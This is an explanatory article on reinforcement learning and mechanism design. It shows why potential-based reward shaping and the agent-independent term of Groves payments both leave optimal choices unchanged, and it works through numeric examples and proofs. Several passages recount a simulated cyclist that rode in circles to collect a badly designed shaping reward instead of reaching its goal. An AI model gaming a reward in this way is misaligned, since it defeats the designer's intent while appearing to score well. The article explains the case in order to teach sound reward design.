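# Potential-based reward shaping and the agent-independent term in Groves payments

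## Rewards, payments and the question of whether they compare

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. The designer adds rewards to those that belong to the task, usually to make the program learn faster. Groves payments come from mechanism design, the part of economics that deals with writing rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. When a group has to choose something together, a Groves payment gives money to each member or takes it away, so that no member gains by lying about what the choice is worth to them.

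Potential-based shaping, the best-known family of shaping rewards, adds a quantity to the program's reward that provably leaves its best behaviour unchanged. Every Groves payment likewise contains a part that provably leaves each member's best report unchanged. This is odd because both additions can be large, and payments usually do affect decisions. An employer who adds a bonus for Saturday work, for example, expects more people to turn up on Saturday.

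### A learner and its rewards

Researchers usually describe the learner's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities, which fix how likely each next state s' is once the learner takes action a in state s. Every transition carries a reward R(s, a, s'). The MDP also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81.

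A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a lottery over actions. Following it produces a stream of rewards, and the discounted return is their sum after discounting: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Write V^π(s) for the expected return from state s under π. The action value is then

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s') ],

the expected return from taking action a once, now, and following π ever after. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return. Write Q* for the action values under optimal play; a learner that knew Q* could behave optimally by taking, in each state, an action with the highest Q* there.

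Garrido-Merchán's running example is a corridor of three cells, L, M and a goal. The learner can step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the learner where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, there are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under optimal play, L is worth 0.857 and M is worth 0.976, which is also the action value of stepping right from M. Stepping left from M and then coming back has an action value of 0.792. The learner's best action at M depends only on which of these two action values is larger.

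A learner does not start out with these numbers. It has to find them by wandering about, and in a corridor of three hundred cells it would wander for a very long time before any reward came in at all. Hence shaping. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, the potential, which is typically a rough guess at how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for each transition the amount

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

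If Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, it equals −2 at L, −1 at M and 0 at the goal. A move from L to M now immediately earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and a move from M back to L earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. The learner therefore gets a signal from its first step toward the goal.

Adding extra rewards is generally risky. Klassen's university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track, without discounting. Each move earns −1, except the final move to the goal, which earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 on every round trip and can repeat the trip forever without going near the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 account of this happening in practice. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated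 cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

A potential fixes the toy example. If Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses an extra 3, and the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a difference of potentials preserves the optimal policy for any choice of potential. They also showed that any other kind of change, apart from the positive linear rescaling familiar from utility theory, can change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP.

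A good guess at the potential function Φ can save the learner a lot of time, while a bad one can waste time but cannot change which policy is optimal. Klassen points out that setting Φ(s) to the optimal value of s would make the optimal value of every state zero in the shaped problem. This would make learning easy, so designers try to approximate the optimal value. In a grid world where each move earns a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, they can use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

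### People with private information

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) addresses a problem that arises in a conglomerate, a firm whose divisions are linked only through the head office. Each division manager observes something about their division that nobody else can see, and sends the head office a message about it. The head office then makes a decision that affects every division's profit, such as how to split a scarce resource between them. A manager who cares only about their own division may do better by sending a false message.

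Groves found a compensation rule that makes it in the managers' own interest to send accurate messages. The head can calculate the compensation from the messages alone, and it is added to each division's own profit. Groves also considered the more obvious scheme of paying managers who do the right thing and dismissing those who do not. He noted that the head could not run it without knowing what the right decisions would have been, and the head relies on the managers' messages to find that out.

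Economists now state the problem without the firm. A group must choose one outcome x from a set. Member i has a private valuation v_i, called i's type, which gives the worth of each outcome to i in money. Each member reports a valuation v̂_i, which need not be the true one. A mechanism consists of a rule f that maps the reports to an outcome, x = f(v̂), and transfers t_1, …, t_n, where t_i is the money that member i receives (a negative t_i is a charge). Garrido-Merchán calls this a direct mechanism, since members only report their types.

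Member i ends up with utility

u_i = v_i(x) + t_i,

the value of the outcome plus the money. Economists call utility of this form quasi-linear. It is a real restriction, because it makes an extra pound worth the same to i whichever outcome the group chooses and however much money i already has.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy if no member can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Writing v̂_−i for the reports of everybody except i, the condition is

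v_i(f(v_i, v̂_−i)) + t_i(v_i, v̂_−i) ≥ v_i(f(v̂_i, v̂_−i)) + t_i(v̂_i, v̂_−i)

for every true valuation v_i, every false report v̂_i, and every set of reports from the others, honest or not. A member facing such a mechanism has no need to guess what anyone else is up to.

The sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid has this property, since a false bid never leaves the bidder better off than an honest one. Garrido-Merchán checks this with numbers. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 wins the item at a price of 7, for a surplus of 3. Bidding 12 gives the same result, while bidding 5 loses the item and leaves no surplus. If the bidder instead values the item at 5, the honest bid loses and leaves a surplus of 0, whereas a bid of 8 wins the item at a price of 7, for a loss of 2.

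### The two formulas

A Groves mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and then pays each member in two parts. Next to the shaping reward it looks like this:

| | Formula | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | The learner, at every transition |
| Groves payment | t_i = Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x) + h_i(v̂_−i) | Member i, once, after the reports are in |

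The sum in the Groves payment is the total value that everybody except member i reports for the chosen outcome, x. It is called the externality term here because it makes member i's payment depend on how the outcome affects everybody else. Member i's report affects this term through x. The other term, h_i, is the agent-independent term. The designer may choose any function for h_i that takes only the others' reports as input.

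The auction fits this pattern. If our bidder wins, the others get nothing of value and the externality term is 0. If our bidder loses, the item goes to the rival who bid 7, and the term is 7. If h_i is −7, our bidder pays 7 after winning (0 − 7 = −7) and nothing after losing (7 − 7 = 0), as in the ordinary rules of the auction. If h_i is 0, our bidder pays nothing after winning and receives 7 after losing. Since our bidder values the item at 10, winning now yields 10 and losing yields 7, so winning is still better by 3 and the best bid is unchanged. The auctioneer, however, is 7 worse off in either case.

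That is the use of h_i. The externality term alone would have the organiser handing money to nearly everyone, and the choice of h_i settles who ends up with how much. In Groves's paper it was only a constant, which he described as a fixed charge on each division, like the price of a franchise. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give the later and more general version, in which h_i may vary with the others' reports. The guarantee has grown as well. Groves proved that honesty is a manager's best choice when the other managers also play their part, and the later version makes it a dominant strategy. (Both they and Garrido-Merchán write the transfer as a charge to the member, so the signs in their formulas are the reverse of those above.)

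Designers thus use F and h_i for quite different purposes. They use F to speed up learning, and in the single-learner problem the total reward matters only as a measure of how well the program did. The term h_i affects how much real money is paid, and someone has to supply that money.

### What the comparison has to explain

One question is whether shaping affects a learner the way h_i affects a member of the group. The comparison has to be with h_i, not the whole Groves payment, because the externality term does change the member's best report, making it the honest one.

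The other question is why an ordinary payment can change which choice is best when neither F nor h_i can. If the auctioneer promises 4 to anyone who loses, the earlier bidder, who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7, gains 3 by winning and 4 by losing, and so should bid below 7. A transfer like this is a side payment: it depends on what the recipient does and can therefore change the recipient's best choice. The bicycle's bonus of 3 worked in the same way.

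Nothing the member reports can alter h_i, but the learner's actions do alter F. In the corridor, a successful step right from L earned 1.1 and a successful step left from M earned −0.8, which looks like a reward for going right and a fine for going left. Judged one transition at a time, F resembles the side payment much more than it resembles h_i. If shaping and h_i do belong together, the property they share cannot be seen in a single payment.

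Garrido-Merchán's monograph, dated November 2026, is the most systematic recent attempt to match concepts in game theory with counterparts in reinforcement learning. It treats reward design as mechanism design with one agent: the designer commits to a reward function, and the learner's optimal policy is its best response. Potential-based shaping then covers the reward changes that leave the best response unchanged. The monograph matches Groves-type transfers instead with the difference reward, which gives each member of a team the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that member were absent or took some default action. Garrido-Merchán attributes the good behaviour of both to the fact that the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent itself does. The same table matches a road toll that charges drivers for the congestion they cause with "Reward shaping that is not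 potential-based", since the toll is a payment meant to change behaviour.

The dictionary includes the payment that changes behaviour and the Groves transfer as a whole, but neither of its two mechanism-design tables has a separate row for h_i or pairs h_i with potential-based shaping. By Garrido-Merchán's standard, two models correspond only if some map between them preserves the value of what the agents do, and with it the set of solutions. It is therefore not enough that two formulas both leave the best choice unchanged. If the models share a form but no such map holds in general, Garrido-Merchán calls the relation a structural analogy.

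## Separating the two parts of a Groves payment

Three agents must decide whether to go ahead with a project. After each pays a share of the cost, agent 1 would gain 6, agent 2 would lose 4 and agent 3 would gain 1. Cancelling is worth 0 to everyone. Each agent knows only their own figure, and the group goes ahead if the reported figures add up to at least 0. The true figures add up to 3, so the project is worth doing.

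Without payments, agent 2 can stop the project by reporting −100, and agent 1 can reverse that by reporting 1,000. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, describes the same temptation to exaggerate when a community splits the cost of a bridge equally. Anyone who values the bridge at more than their share should claim that it is worth its whole cost to them, and anyone who values it at less should claim that it is worth nothing. Groves payments remove this temptation, and the project example is small enough to show which part of the payment removes it.

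### Why honesty is the best report

If h_i is 0, each agent receives only the externality term, which is the sum of the other agents' reported values for the outcome. When all three are honest and the project goes ahead, agent 1 receives −4 + 1 = −3, so it pays 3. Agent 2 receives 6 + 1 = 7, and agent 3 receives 6 − 4 = 2. Adding each agent's own value gives 6 − 3, −4 + 7 and 1 + 2, so each ends up with 3, the project's total value to the group. If the group cancels the project, each ends up with 0. Agent 2 could still stop the project by reporting −100, but it would now end up with 0 instead of 3.

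The general proof follows the same route. Suppose that agent i's report leads the mechanism to choose outcome x. Agent i's utility is then

u_i = v_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x) + h_i(v̂_−i).

We write W_i(x) for the sum of the first two terms, which is agent i's true value for x plus the value the others report for it. Agent i can influence W_i only by changing which x the mechanism chooses, and cannot influence h_i at all, so agent i wants the outcome with the highest W_i. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and that total equals W_i when i reports honestly. An honest report therefore gets agent i an outcome at least as good as any other report would.

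Let x* be the outcome after an honest report and x' the outcome after some other report. The gain from honesty is

[W_i(x*) + h_i(v̂_−i)] − [W_i(x') + h_i(v̂_−i)] = W_i(x*) − W_i(x') ≥ 0.

This is Groves's theorem in its modern form, and Apt proves it in three lines. The others' reports are the same in both brackets, so the agent-independent term has the same value in each and cancels, however large it is.

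Honesty is each agent's best policy even if the others misreport. Suppose agent 1 reports 2 instead of 6. The reports now add up to −1, so the group cancels the project and agent 2 gets 0. Agent 2 could save the project by reporting −3, but would then end up with −4 + 2 + 1 = −1. Agent 2 therefore still does best by reporting honestly, even though the group loses a project worth 3. The group is guaranteed the best decision only if everyone reports honestly.

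The theorem also allows other reports to be as good as the honest one. Any report of 3 or more from agent 1 leads to the same decision and payment as the true figure of 6.

The designer cannot save money by paying only half the externality term. Agent 2 would then get −4 + 3.5 = −0.5 from the project and 0 from cancelling it, and would go back to reporting −100. Agent 2 bears its own loss of 4 in full, so the others' values have to count in full too. Groves also considered an ordinary profit-sharing plan, in which each employee gets a salary plus a fraction of the firm's total profit. Any positive fraction works there because it scales down the employee's own contribution along with everyone else's. A designer who finds the mechanism too expensive has to look for savings in h_i.

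### The Clarke pivot rule

With h_i = 0, the transfers total −3 + 7 + 2 = 6, which someone outside the group must pay, so savings are needed. Each agent's value appears in the externality terms of the other two, so these terms always add up to twice the total value of the project. With n agents, they add up to n − 1 times the total value of the outcome.

The usual remedy is the Clarke pivot rule, which sets

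h_i(v̂_−i) = −max_x Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x).

The maximum is the highest total value the others could have had, by their own reports, if they had chosen without agent i. The transfer to agent i is the others' total reported value for the actual outcome minus this maximum, so agent i pays exactly the loss its presence causes them. The transfer is never positive because the actual outcome cannot give the others more than the maximum. Difference rewards use a similar subtraction.

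Without agent 1, the other two would cancel the project, because their reports add up to −3. Agent 1 changes the decision and costs them a total of 3, so agent 1 pays 3. Without agent 2 the total would be 7, and without agent 3 it would be 2. The project would go ahead in both cases, so neither agent changes the decision and neither pays.

| Agent | Own value | Transfer if h_i = 0 | Utility if h_i = 0 | Clarke's h_i | Transfer under Clarke | Utility under Clarke |
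|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 7 | 3 | −7 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 9 | −9 | −3 | 0 |

The deficit of 6 has become a surplus of 3, and agent 2 now loses 4 instead of gaining 3. Agent 2 still has no reason to go back to lying, because a report that cancels the project would leave it with 0 − 7 = −7, which is 3 worse than −4, just as 0 was 3 worse than 3. Agent 3 would fall from 1 to −2. Under either choice of h_i, cancelling the project lowers every agent's payoff by exactly 3.

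The rule is named after Edward Clarke, but the oldest mechanism of this kind is the second-price auction, which Apt credits to Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) deals with goods such as parks, where the community also has to decide how much to provide. Society first assigns each participant a price per unit, so that the prices add up to the marginal cost. Each participant then reports how much each additional unit is worth to them, and pays a fixed charge and a variable charge.

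To find a participant's fixed charge, Clarke replaces their report with their assigned price. He works out how much of the good the community would then provide, and charges the participant the assigned price for each unit of that quantity. The variable charge applies to the difference between that quantity and the actual one. For each extra unit, the participant pays whatever part of the marginal cost the others' reported values do not cover. If the actual quantity is lower, the participant gets a rebate on the same terms.

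Clarke used "fixed" to mean that a participant's own report cannot change the charge, though the charge varies with the others' reports. This is the defining property of h_i, and Clarke described it two years before Groves published his version with a constant.

### A refund that looks harmless

Under the pivot rule, the group has built its project and paid the organiser a total of 3. Suppose the organiser has no use for the money and returns 1 to each agent. This refund seems neutral because every agent gets the same amount, whatever they reported.

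Agent 3, who gained 1 before the refund, now gets 2. But suppose agent 3 reports 0 instead of 1. The reports add up to 2, so the project still goes ahead, and agents 2 and 3 still pay nothing. The other two agents' reports now add up to −4, so agent 1's tax rises from 3 to 4. Agent 3's share of the refund rises to 4/3, so agent 3 ends up with 7/3.

Agent 3 can do even better by reporting −2, the lowest report at which the project still goes ahead. Agent 1 then pays 6, each agent gets a refund of 2, and agent 3 ends up with 3. By the same reasoning, agent 2 would report −7, so that agent 1 pays 6 and agent 3 pays 1 if they both report honestly. But if agents 2 and 3 both misreport in this way, the reports add up to 6 − 7 − 2 = −3, and the group cancels a worthwhile project.

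The problem is that agent 3 can affect its own refund. The refund is a third of the total tax, which includes agent 1's tax, and agent 1's tax depends on agent 3's report. This dependence is easy to miss because it runs through another agent's payment, and treating all agents equally does not remove it. A designer can check a proposed refund by holding everyone else's reports fixed, changing one agent's report, and seeing whether that agent's refund changes.

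The organiser could instead pay each agent 1 before anyone reports. If all three are honest, they end up with the same money as under the equal refund. But agent 3 now gains nothing by reporting 0 or −2, since it has already received its payment of 1 and agent 1's tax goes to the organiser. Clarke proposed essentially this for the surplus from his own scheme. The government would estimate how much it would collect and hand out that sum before people revealed their demands. It would accept any difference between the estimate and the amount it then collected.

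### What the term does decide

Since h_i determines how much the mechanism collects or pays out, a designer might hope to choose it so that the transfers always add up to zero, which is called budget balance.

In the example, starting from h_i = 0 and charging each agent a flat 2 balances the budget, with transfers of −5, 5 and 0. But the organiser would have to know beforehand that the project was worth 3 in total. If agent 1's value were 9 instead of 6, the externality terms would add up to 12, and the three charges of 2 would leave a deficit of 6. The organiser could balance the budget every time by calculating the charge from the reports, but the charge would then depend on each agent's own report, which is the same problem the equal refund had.

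More elaborate choices of h_i fail as well. The externality terms add up to 2W, where W is the reported value of the chosen outcome, so the budget balances only if the three h_i add up to −2W for every set of reports. If each agent reports either 2 or −1, there are eight cases. We can total h_1 + h_2 + h_3 over these cases, adding it when an even number of agents report −1 and subtracting it when an odd number do. The cases form pairs that differ only in agent 1's report. Within each pair h_1 is the same and the signs are opposite, so h_1 cancels. h_2 and h_3 cancel in the same way, so the total is 0.

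We can take the same signed sum for W. W is 6 when everyone reports 2, 3 in each of the three cases with a single −1, and 0 in the other four cases. The signed sum is 6 − 9 = −3, so the signed sum of −2W is 6. Balancing the budget in all eight cases would require this sum to be 0, so no choice of h_i can do it.

Some money therefore has to enter or leave the group. Under the pivot rule it can only leave, and the group sometimes gets little in return. Apt gives the example of a bridge that costs 30, to be shared equally. In one case, the three citizens value it at 4, 3 and 22, a total of 29, so the community does not build it. Yet the first citizen pays 5 and the second pays 6, because each one's valuation changed the decision from building to not building. Apt notes that every truthful mechanism for this problem that needs no outside money has the same defect.

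Clarke expected the surplus to be trivial in practice. Under some simplifying assumptions, he estimated it at (D²/2)/(n − 1) of the total cost, where D is the relative gap between a person's assigned price and the value they put on the last unit. With more than ten participants and a gap of 10%, that is at most 0.05% of the cost. Apt's three citizens, who pay 11 over a bridge costing 30, are far from those conditions. Some Groves mechanisms always have to pay out. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (Apt, Arbab and Ma, 2018) mentions buying a path through a network, where the central authority pays the players along the path.

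The term also affects whether agents take part. Suppose the organiser charges agent 3 a further 5. Agent 3's best report is still 1, because it owes the 5 whatever it reports. But it now ends up with −4, so if it is free to stay out, it will do so to avoid the charge.

An agent's payoff from staying away depends on what happens in its absence. If the others build the project without agent 2, agent 2 still loses 4, and the pivot rule leaves it no worse off than that. In general, an honest agent i does at least as well under the pivot rule as it would if the others chose without it. The mechanism can always choose the outcome that the others would pick on their own. It chooses a different one only if agent i's gain at least covers the others' loss, and agent i pays only the amount of that loss.

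If agent 2 can avoid the project altogether, though, it will prefer to do so, because avoiding it yields 0 and the pivot rule yields −4. The organiser could raise h_2 by 4, which would leave an overall deficit of 1. But the right amount of compensation depends on agent 2's loss, which only agent 2 knows, and h_2 cannot depend on agent 2's report. With the same increase, an agent with a loss of 6 would still refuse, and one with a loss of 1 would gain 3.

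The term h_i also determines how much of the surplus goes back to the group. This matters where nobody is supposed to profit from the payments, such as when airlines divide take-off slots among themselves. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis et al., 2013) describes any Groves mechanism as the pivot rule plus a refund to each agent that depends only on the others' reports. In many settings, only Groves mechanisms combine efficient decisions with dominant-strategy honesty, so a designer who insists on both can adjust only the refund.

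One such refund goes back to Bailey and Cavallo. For each agent i, the organiser calculates the lowest total tax the pivot rule could have collected across all the reports i could have made, keeping the others' reports fixed. Agent i gets 1/n of that minimum. Agent i's actual report does not affect the refund, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. The organiser cannot run a deficit, because each of the n refunds is at most 1/n of the tax actually collected.

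In a second-price auction from Apt's primer, the bids are 18, 21 and 24, so the price is 21. Each bidder is refunded a third of the lowest price that could have resulted from changing their own bid. That price is 21 for the lowest bidder and 18 for each of the other two, so the refunds are 7, 6 and 6, and 19 of the 21 goes back to the bidders.

The same rule returns nothing in the three-agent project. If agent 3 had reported 4, nobody would have owed any tax, so agent 3's minimum is 0. The other two agents' minimums are also 0, because a report of −1 from either would have brought the tax to 0. Guo and colleagues cite a result that Hervé Moulin proved in 1986 for groups choosing among alternatives that cost nothing to carry out. It applies to this project because the project's values are already net of cost. Moulin showed that no other Groves mechanism that avoids deficits can match the pivot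 rule's total utility in every case and beat it in some. A refund rule that gives the three agents back part of their tax of 3 must therefore leave the group worse off than the pivot rule would under some other set of reports.

For projects with a cost, such as Apt's bridge, Guo and colleagues found that no other Groves mechanism dominates the pivot rule in this sense if the agents split the cost equally. Some do when the shares are unequal, but each of them sometimes has to pay an agent money.

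## Testing whether a reward change leaves the optimal policies alone

Unlike h_i, a shaping reward changes with almost every action, so it must leave the optimal policies unchanged in some other way. A problem with only two routes shows how.

In the start state, the learner can choose "short", which ends the episode with a reward of 5, or "long", which gives no reward and leads to a middle state. The only action in the middle state gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, "short" is worth 5 and "long" is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so "long" is better by 2.2.

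Suppose the designer adds shaping with a potential of 3 at the start, 10 in the middle and 0 at the end. The short route earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. On the long route, the first step earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and the second an extra 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, so the rewards become 6 and −2. The short route is now worth 2 and the long route 6 − 0.9 × 2 = 4.2. Both routes have lost 3, so the gap is still 2.2.

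The middle state's potential had no effect on the total. It added 9 on the way in and took away 10 one step later, which is 9 after discounting. Any other number would have cancelled in the same way:

| Potential at start, middle, end | Reward for short | Rewards on long | Value of short | Value of long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5 | 0, then 8 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 3, 10, 0 | 2 | 6, then −2 | 2 | 4.2 |
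| 3, −20, 0 | 2 | −21, then 28 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 7.2, 8, 0 | −2.2 | 0, then 0 | −2.2 | 0 |

The potential of −20 is a very poor guess. A learner that looked only at its next reward would avoid the long route, which now begins with a loss of 21. But the long route is still better by 2.2 for a learner that counts both steps.

The last row uses the optimal value of each state as its potential. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved that under this potential every optimal action has an expected immediate reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The learner can then identify mistakes from immediate rewards, without waiting for later ones. The optimal values are unknown before the task is solved, so Zou and colleagues trained a neural network on a family of similar tasks to approximate them.

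### Two proofs

Take any route through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards along it is

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same discount and opposite signs, so the sum telescopes to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term is 0 if the route ends in a state with potential 0, and it tends to 0 on an endless route if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s_0) is left in either case. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the proof in this form. The learner does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. This is also true when transitions are random, because the equation holds for each possible route and therefore for their average.

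The other proof works one state at a time. Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max_{a'} Q*(s', a') ],

so an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_{a'} (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ].

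This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the optimal action value after shaping must be Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. In the example, the values of both actions at the start fall by 3, and the value of the middle state's only action falls by 10, from 8 to −2.

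The same subtraction works for the action values of any policy, optimal or not. Shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies, as noted in the lecture on Ng and colleagues. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum still falls 0.1 short after shaping. This matters because learners often stop before they reach the optimum.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of each action value and correct it after every step. The correction is proportional to the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, minus the current estimate. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same corrections throughout as one that receives none but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s).

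In the example, suppose both learners try long. The shaped learner, whose initial estimates are all 0, receives 6, so its estimate was too low by 6. The unshaped learner, whose initial estimates are 3 in the start state and 10 in the middle state, receives 0, so its estimate was too low by 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. In this sense, shaping is a first guess about the action values, which experience then corrects.

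*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) relies on this tolerance of bad guesses. Müller and Kudenko show pairs of images from a simulated robot task to a small vision-language model, a program that takes pictures and text as input, and have it pick the image closer to the goal. They then train a potential on its answers. An earlier method used such answers to build the reward itself, so wrong answers could change which policy was optimal. When the answers are used only to train a potential, errors slow learning but don't change the optimal policy.

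Müller and Kudenko also keep the potential below 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the last step still gives at least 0.1 after shaping. The proofs do not require this limit, but it keeps the goal attractive to an agent that is still learning. The proofs do require the potential to be 0 in every state that ends an episode. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee is for a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko keep retraining theirs, and rely on a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko to potentials that change over time.

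### Adding up the routes

The telescoping sum also gives a test for reward changes that nobody designed as shaping. The test is to compute, for each starting state, the discounted sum of the added reward alone along every route to the end, or along the whole route if it never ends. If, for every state, all the routes from that state have the same sum, the change does not alter the optimal policies, whatever the original rewards are. Otherwise, only the differences between the sums for routes from the same state can affect what is optimal.

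Suppose the designer of the two-route problem pays an extra 2 for choosing short. The sums are 2 for the short route and 0 for the long one, so the change fails the test. Long is still optimal, because it is worth 7.2 and short is now worth only 7. With an extra 3, short would be worth 8 and become optimal. A change that fails the test may still be harmless, but only if the differences it creates are too small to overturn the original ranking. To check this, the designer needs some idea of the original values, which are usually what the learner is meant to find out.

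The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a cyclist rode in circles. On each lap, it collected a reward while moving closer to the goal and received no penalty while moving away.

In the toy version of the problem, each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. The direct route earns the bonus on three moves before the final step to the goal, for a total of 9. Each detour of one step back and one step forward adds 3, so routes with detours total 12, 15 and so on without limit. If the bonus comes from a potential instead, every route to the goal totals 9. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that did not come from a potential.

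With discounting, adding up the rewards around a loop is not enough. In the three-cell corridor from earlier, shaping paid 1.1 for moving from L to M and −0.8 for moving back, so one round trip has a discounted sum of 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, which looks like the cyclist's problem again.

But the learner is back at L two steps later, and everything it can still earn from shaping is discounted by a factor of 0.81. The direct route from L earns 1.1 and then 1, for a discounted sum of 2. A round trip followed by the direct route has the same sum, 0.38 + 0.81 × 2 = 2, because the 0.38 gained on the loop exactly makes up for the delay. Going back and forth forever also earns 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.

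If the designer kept the rewards for moving right but dropped the fine of 0.8 for moving left, the direct route would still collect 2. Going back and forth forever would collect 1.1 / 0.19, or about 5.8. The goal itself is worth only 0.9 from L even if every step succeeds, so the learner would do better by never reaching it.

### Shaping as a gradient

A task that contains a loop has infinitely many routes, so a designer can't add up the rewards along every one. Jenner and colleagues' treatment of shaping leads to checks that a designer can finish. They represent the MDP as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each possible transition. A potential assigns a number to each point, and a reward function assigns a number to each arrow.

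Without discounting, the gradient of a potential on a graph is the difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) along each arrow. If the potential is the height of each point on a hill, the gradient is the amount a walker climbs from one point to the next. The net climb from the bottom to the top is the same by every path, because any descent along the way has to be climbed again. Physicists call a force such as gravity conservative because the energy needed to move something against it depends only on where the object starts and finishes.

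Jenner and colleagues include the discount factor in the gradient, which makes it γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the shaping reward. They call a reward function conservative if any two endless routes from the same state have the same discounted sum of rewards. (They treat an episode that ends as endless, with the learner staying in the final state and earning nothing.) They prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. Any conservative reward change is therefore potential-based shaping.

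The result also shows how to recover the potential. For each state s, Φ(s) is minus the sum of the discounted extra rewards along one chosen route from s to the end. The change is shaping if the extra reward on every transition from s to s' equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s). If a transition fails this check, two routes from s must have different sums.

In the first shaped version of the two-route problem, the extra rewards were −3 for short, and 6 and then −10 for long. The total extra reward from the middle is −10, so the middle state's potential is 10. The total from the start by the short route is −3, so the start's potential is 3. The transition from the start to the middle should then have an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and it does. The bonus of 2 for short fails the same check. The potentials calculated along the long route are all 0, so the extra reward for short should also be 0, but it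 is 2.

A still more local check adapts the idea of curl from vector calculus. Jenner and colleagues call two two-step routes with the same start and end states a diamond, and define its curl as the difference between the discounted sums of rewards along the two routes. Shaping rewards have zero curl on every diamond. In the two-route problem, one route of the diamond is "short, then stay at the end" and the other is "long, then finish". The curl is −3 − (6 − 9) = 0 for the shaping rewards and 2 for the bonus.

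Zero curl does not always guarantee that a change is neutral. Suppose the learner starts at 0 on a number line and can only move away from 0, up or down, forever. The two routes never meet, so there is no diamond on which to detect a difference, even if the designer rewards every step up and no step down. Jenner and colleagues prove that zero curl is enough if any two transitions out of the same state can reach a common state one step later.

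In a finite task, their framework also splits every reward function into a gradient and a remainder with zero divergence. Zero divergence means that, after weighting the transitions, the total reward on each state's outgoing transitions equals the discounted total on its incoming ones. The split is unique for a given choice of weights. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same remainder, so a designer can compare two rewards by removing the gradient from each and measuring the distance between the remainders.

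### Other changes that pass

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant multiplies every policy's return by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. Tripling the rewards in the two-route problem raises the values from 5 and 7.2 to 15 and 21.6. The constant has to apply to the whole reward, because doubling only the reward for the short route would raise its value to 10 and make it the better choice, just as halving only the externality term spoiled the Groves payment.

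Adding a constant k to every reward is neutral in a discounted task that never ends. Each policy collects an extra k + γk + γ²k + …, which adds up to k/(1 − γ). With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, every return rises by 10. This is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state, Φ = −k/(1 − γ), since

γΦ − Φ = (1 − γ) × k/(1 − γ) = k.

In a task that ends, longer routes collect the constant more often, so the shift can change which route is best.

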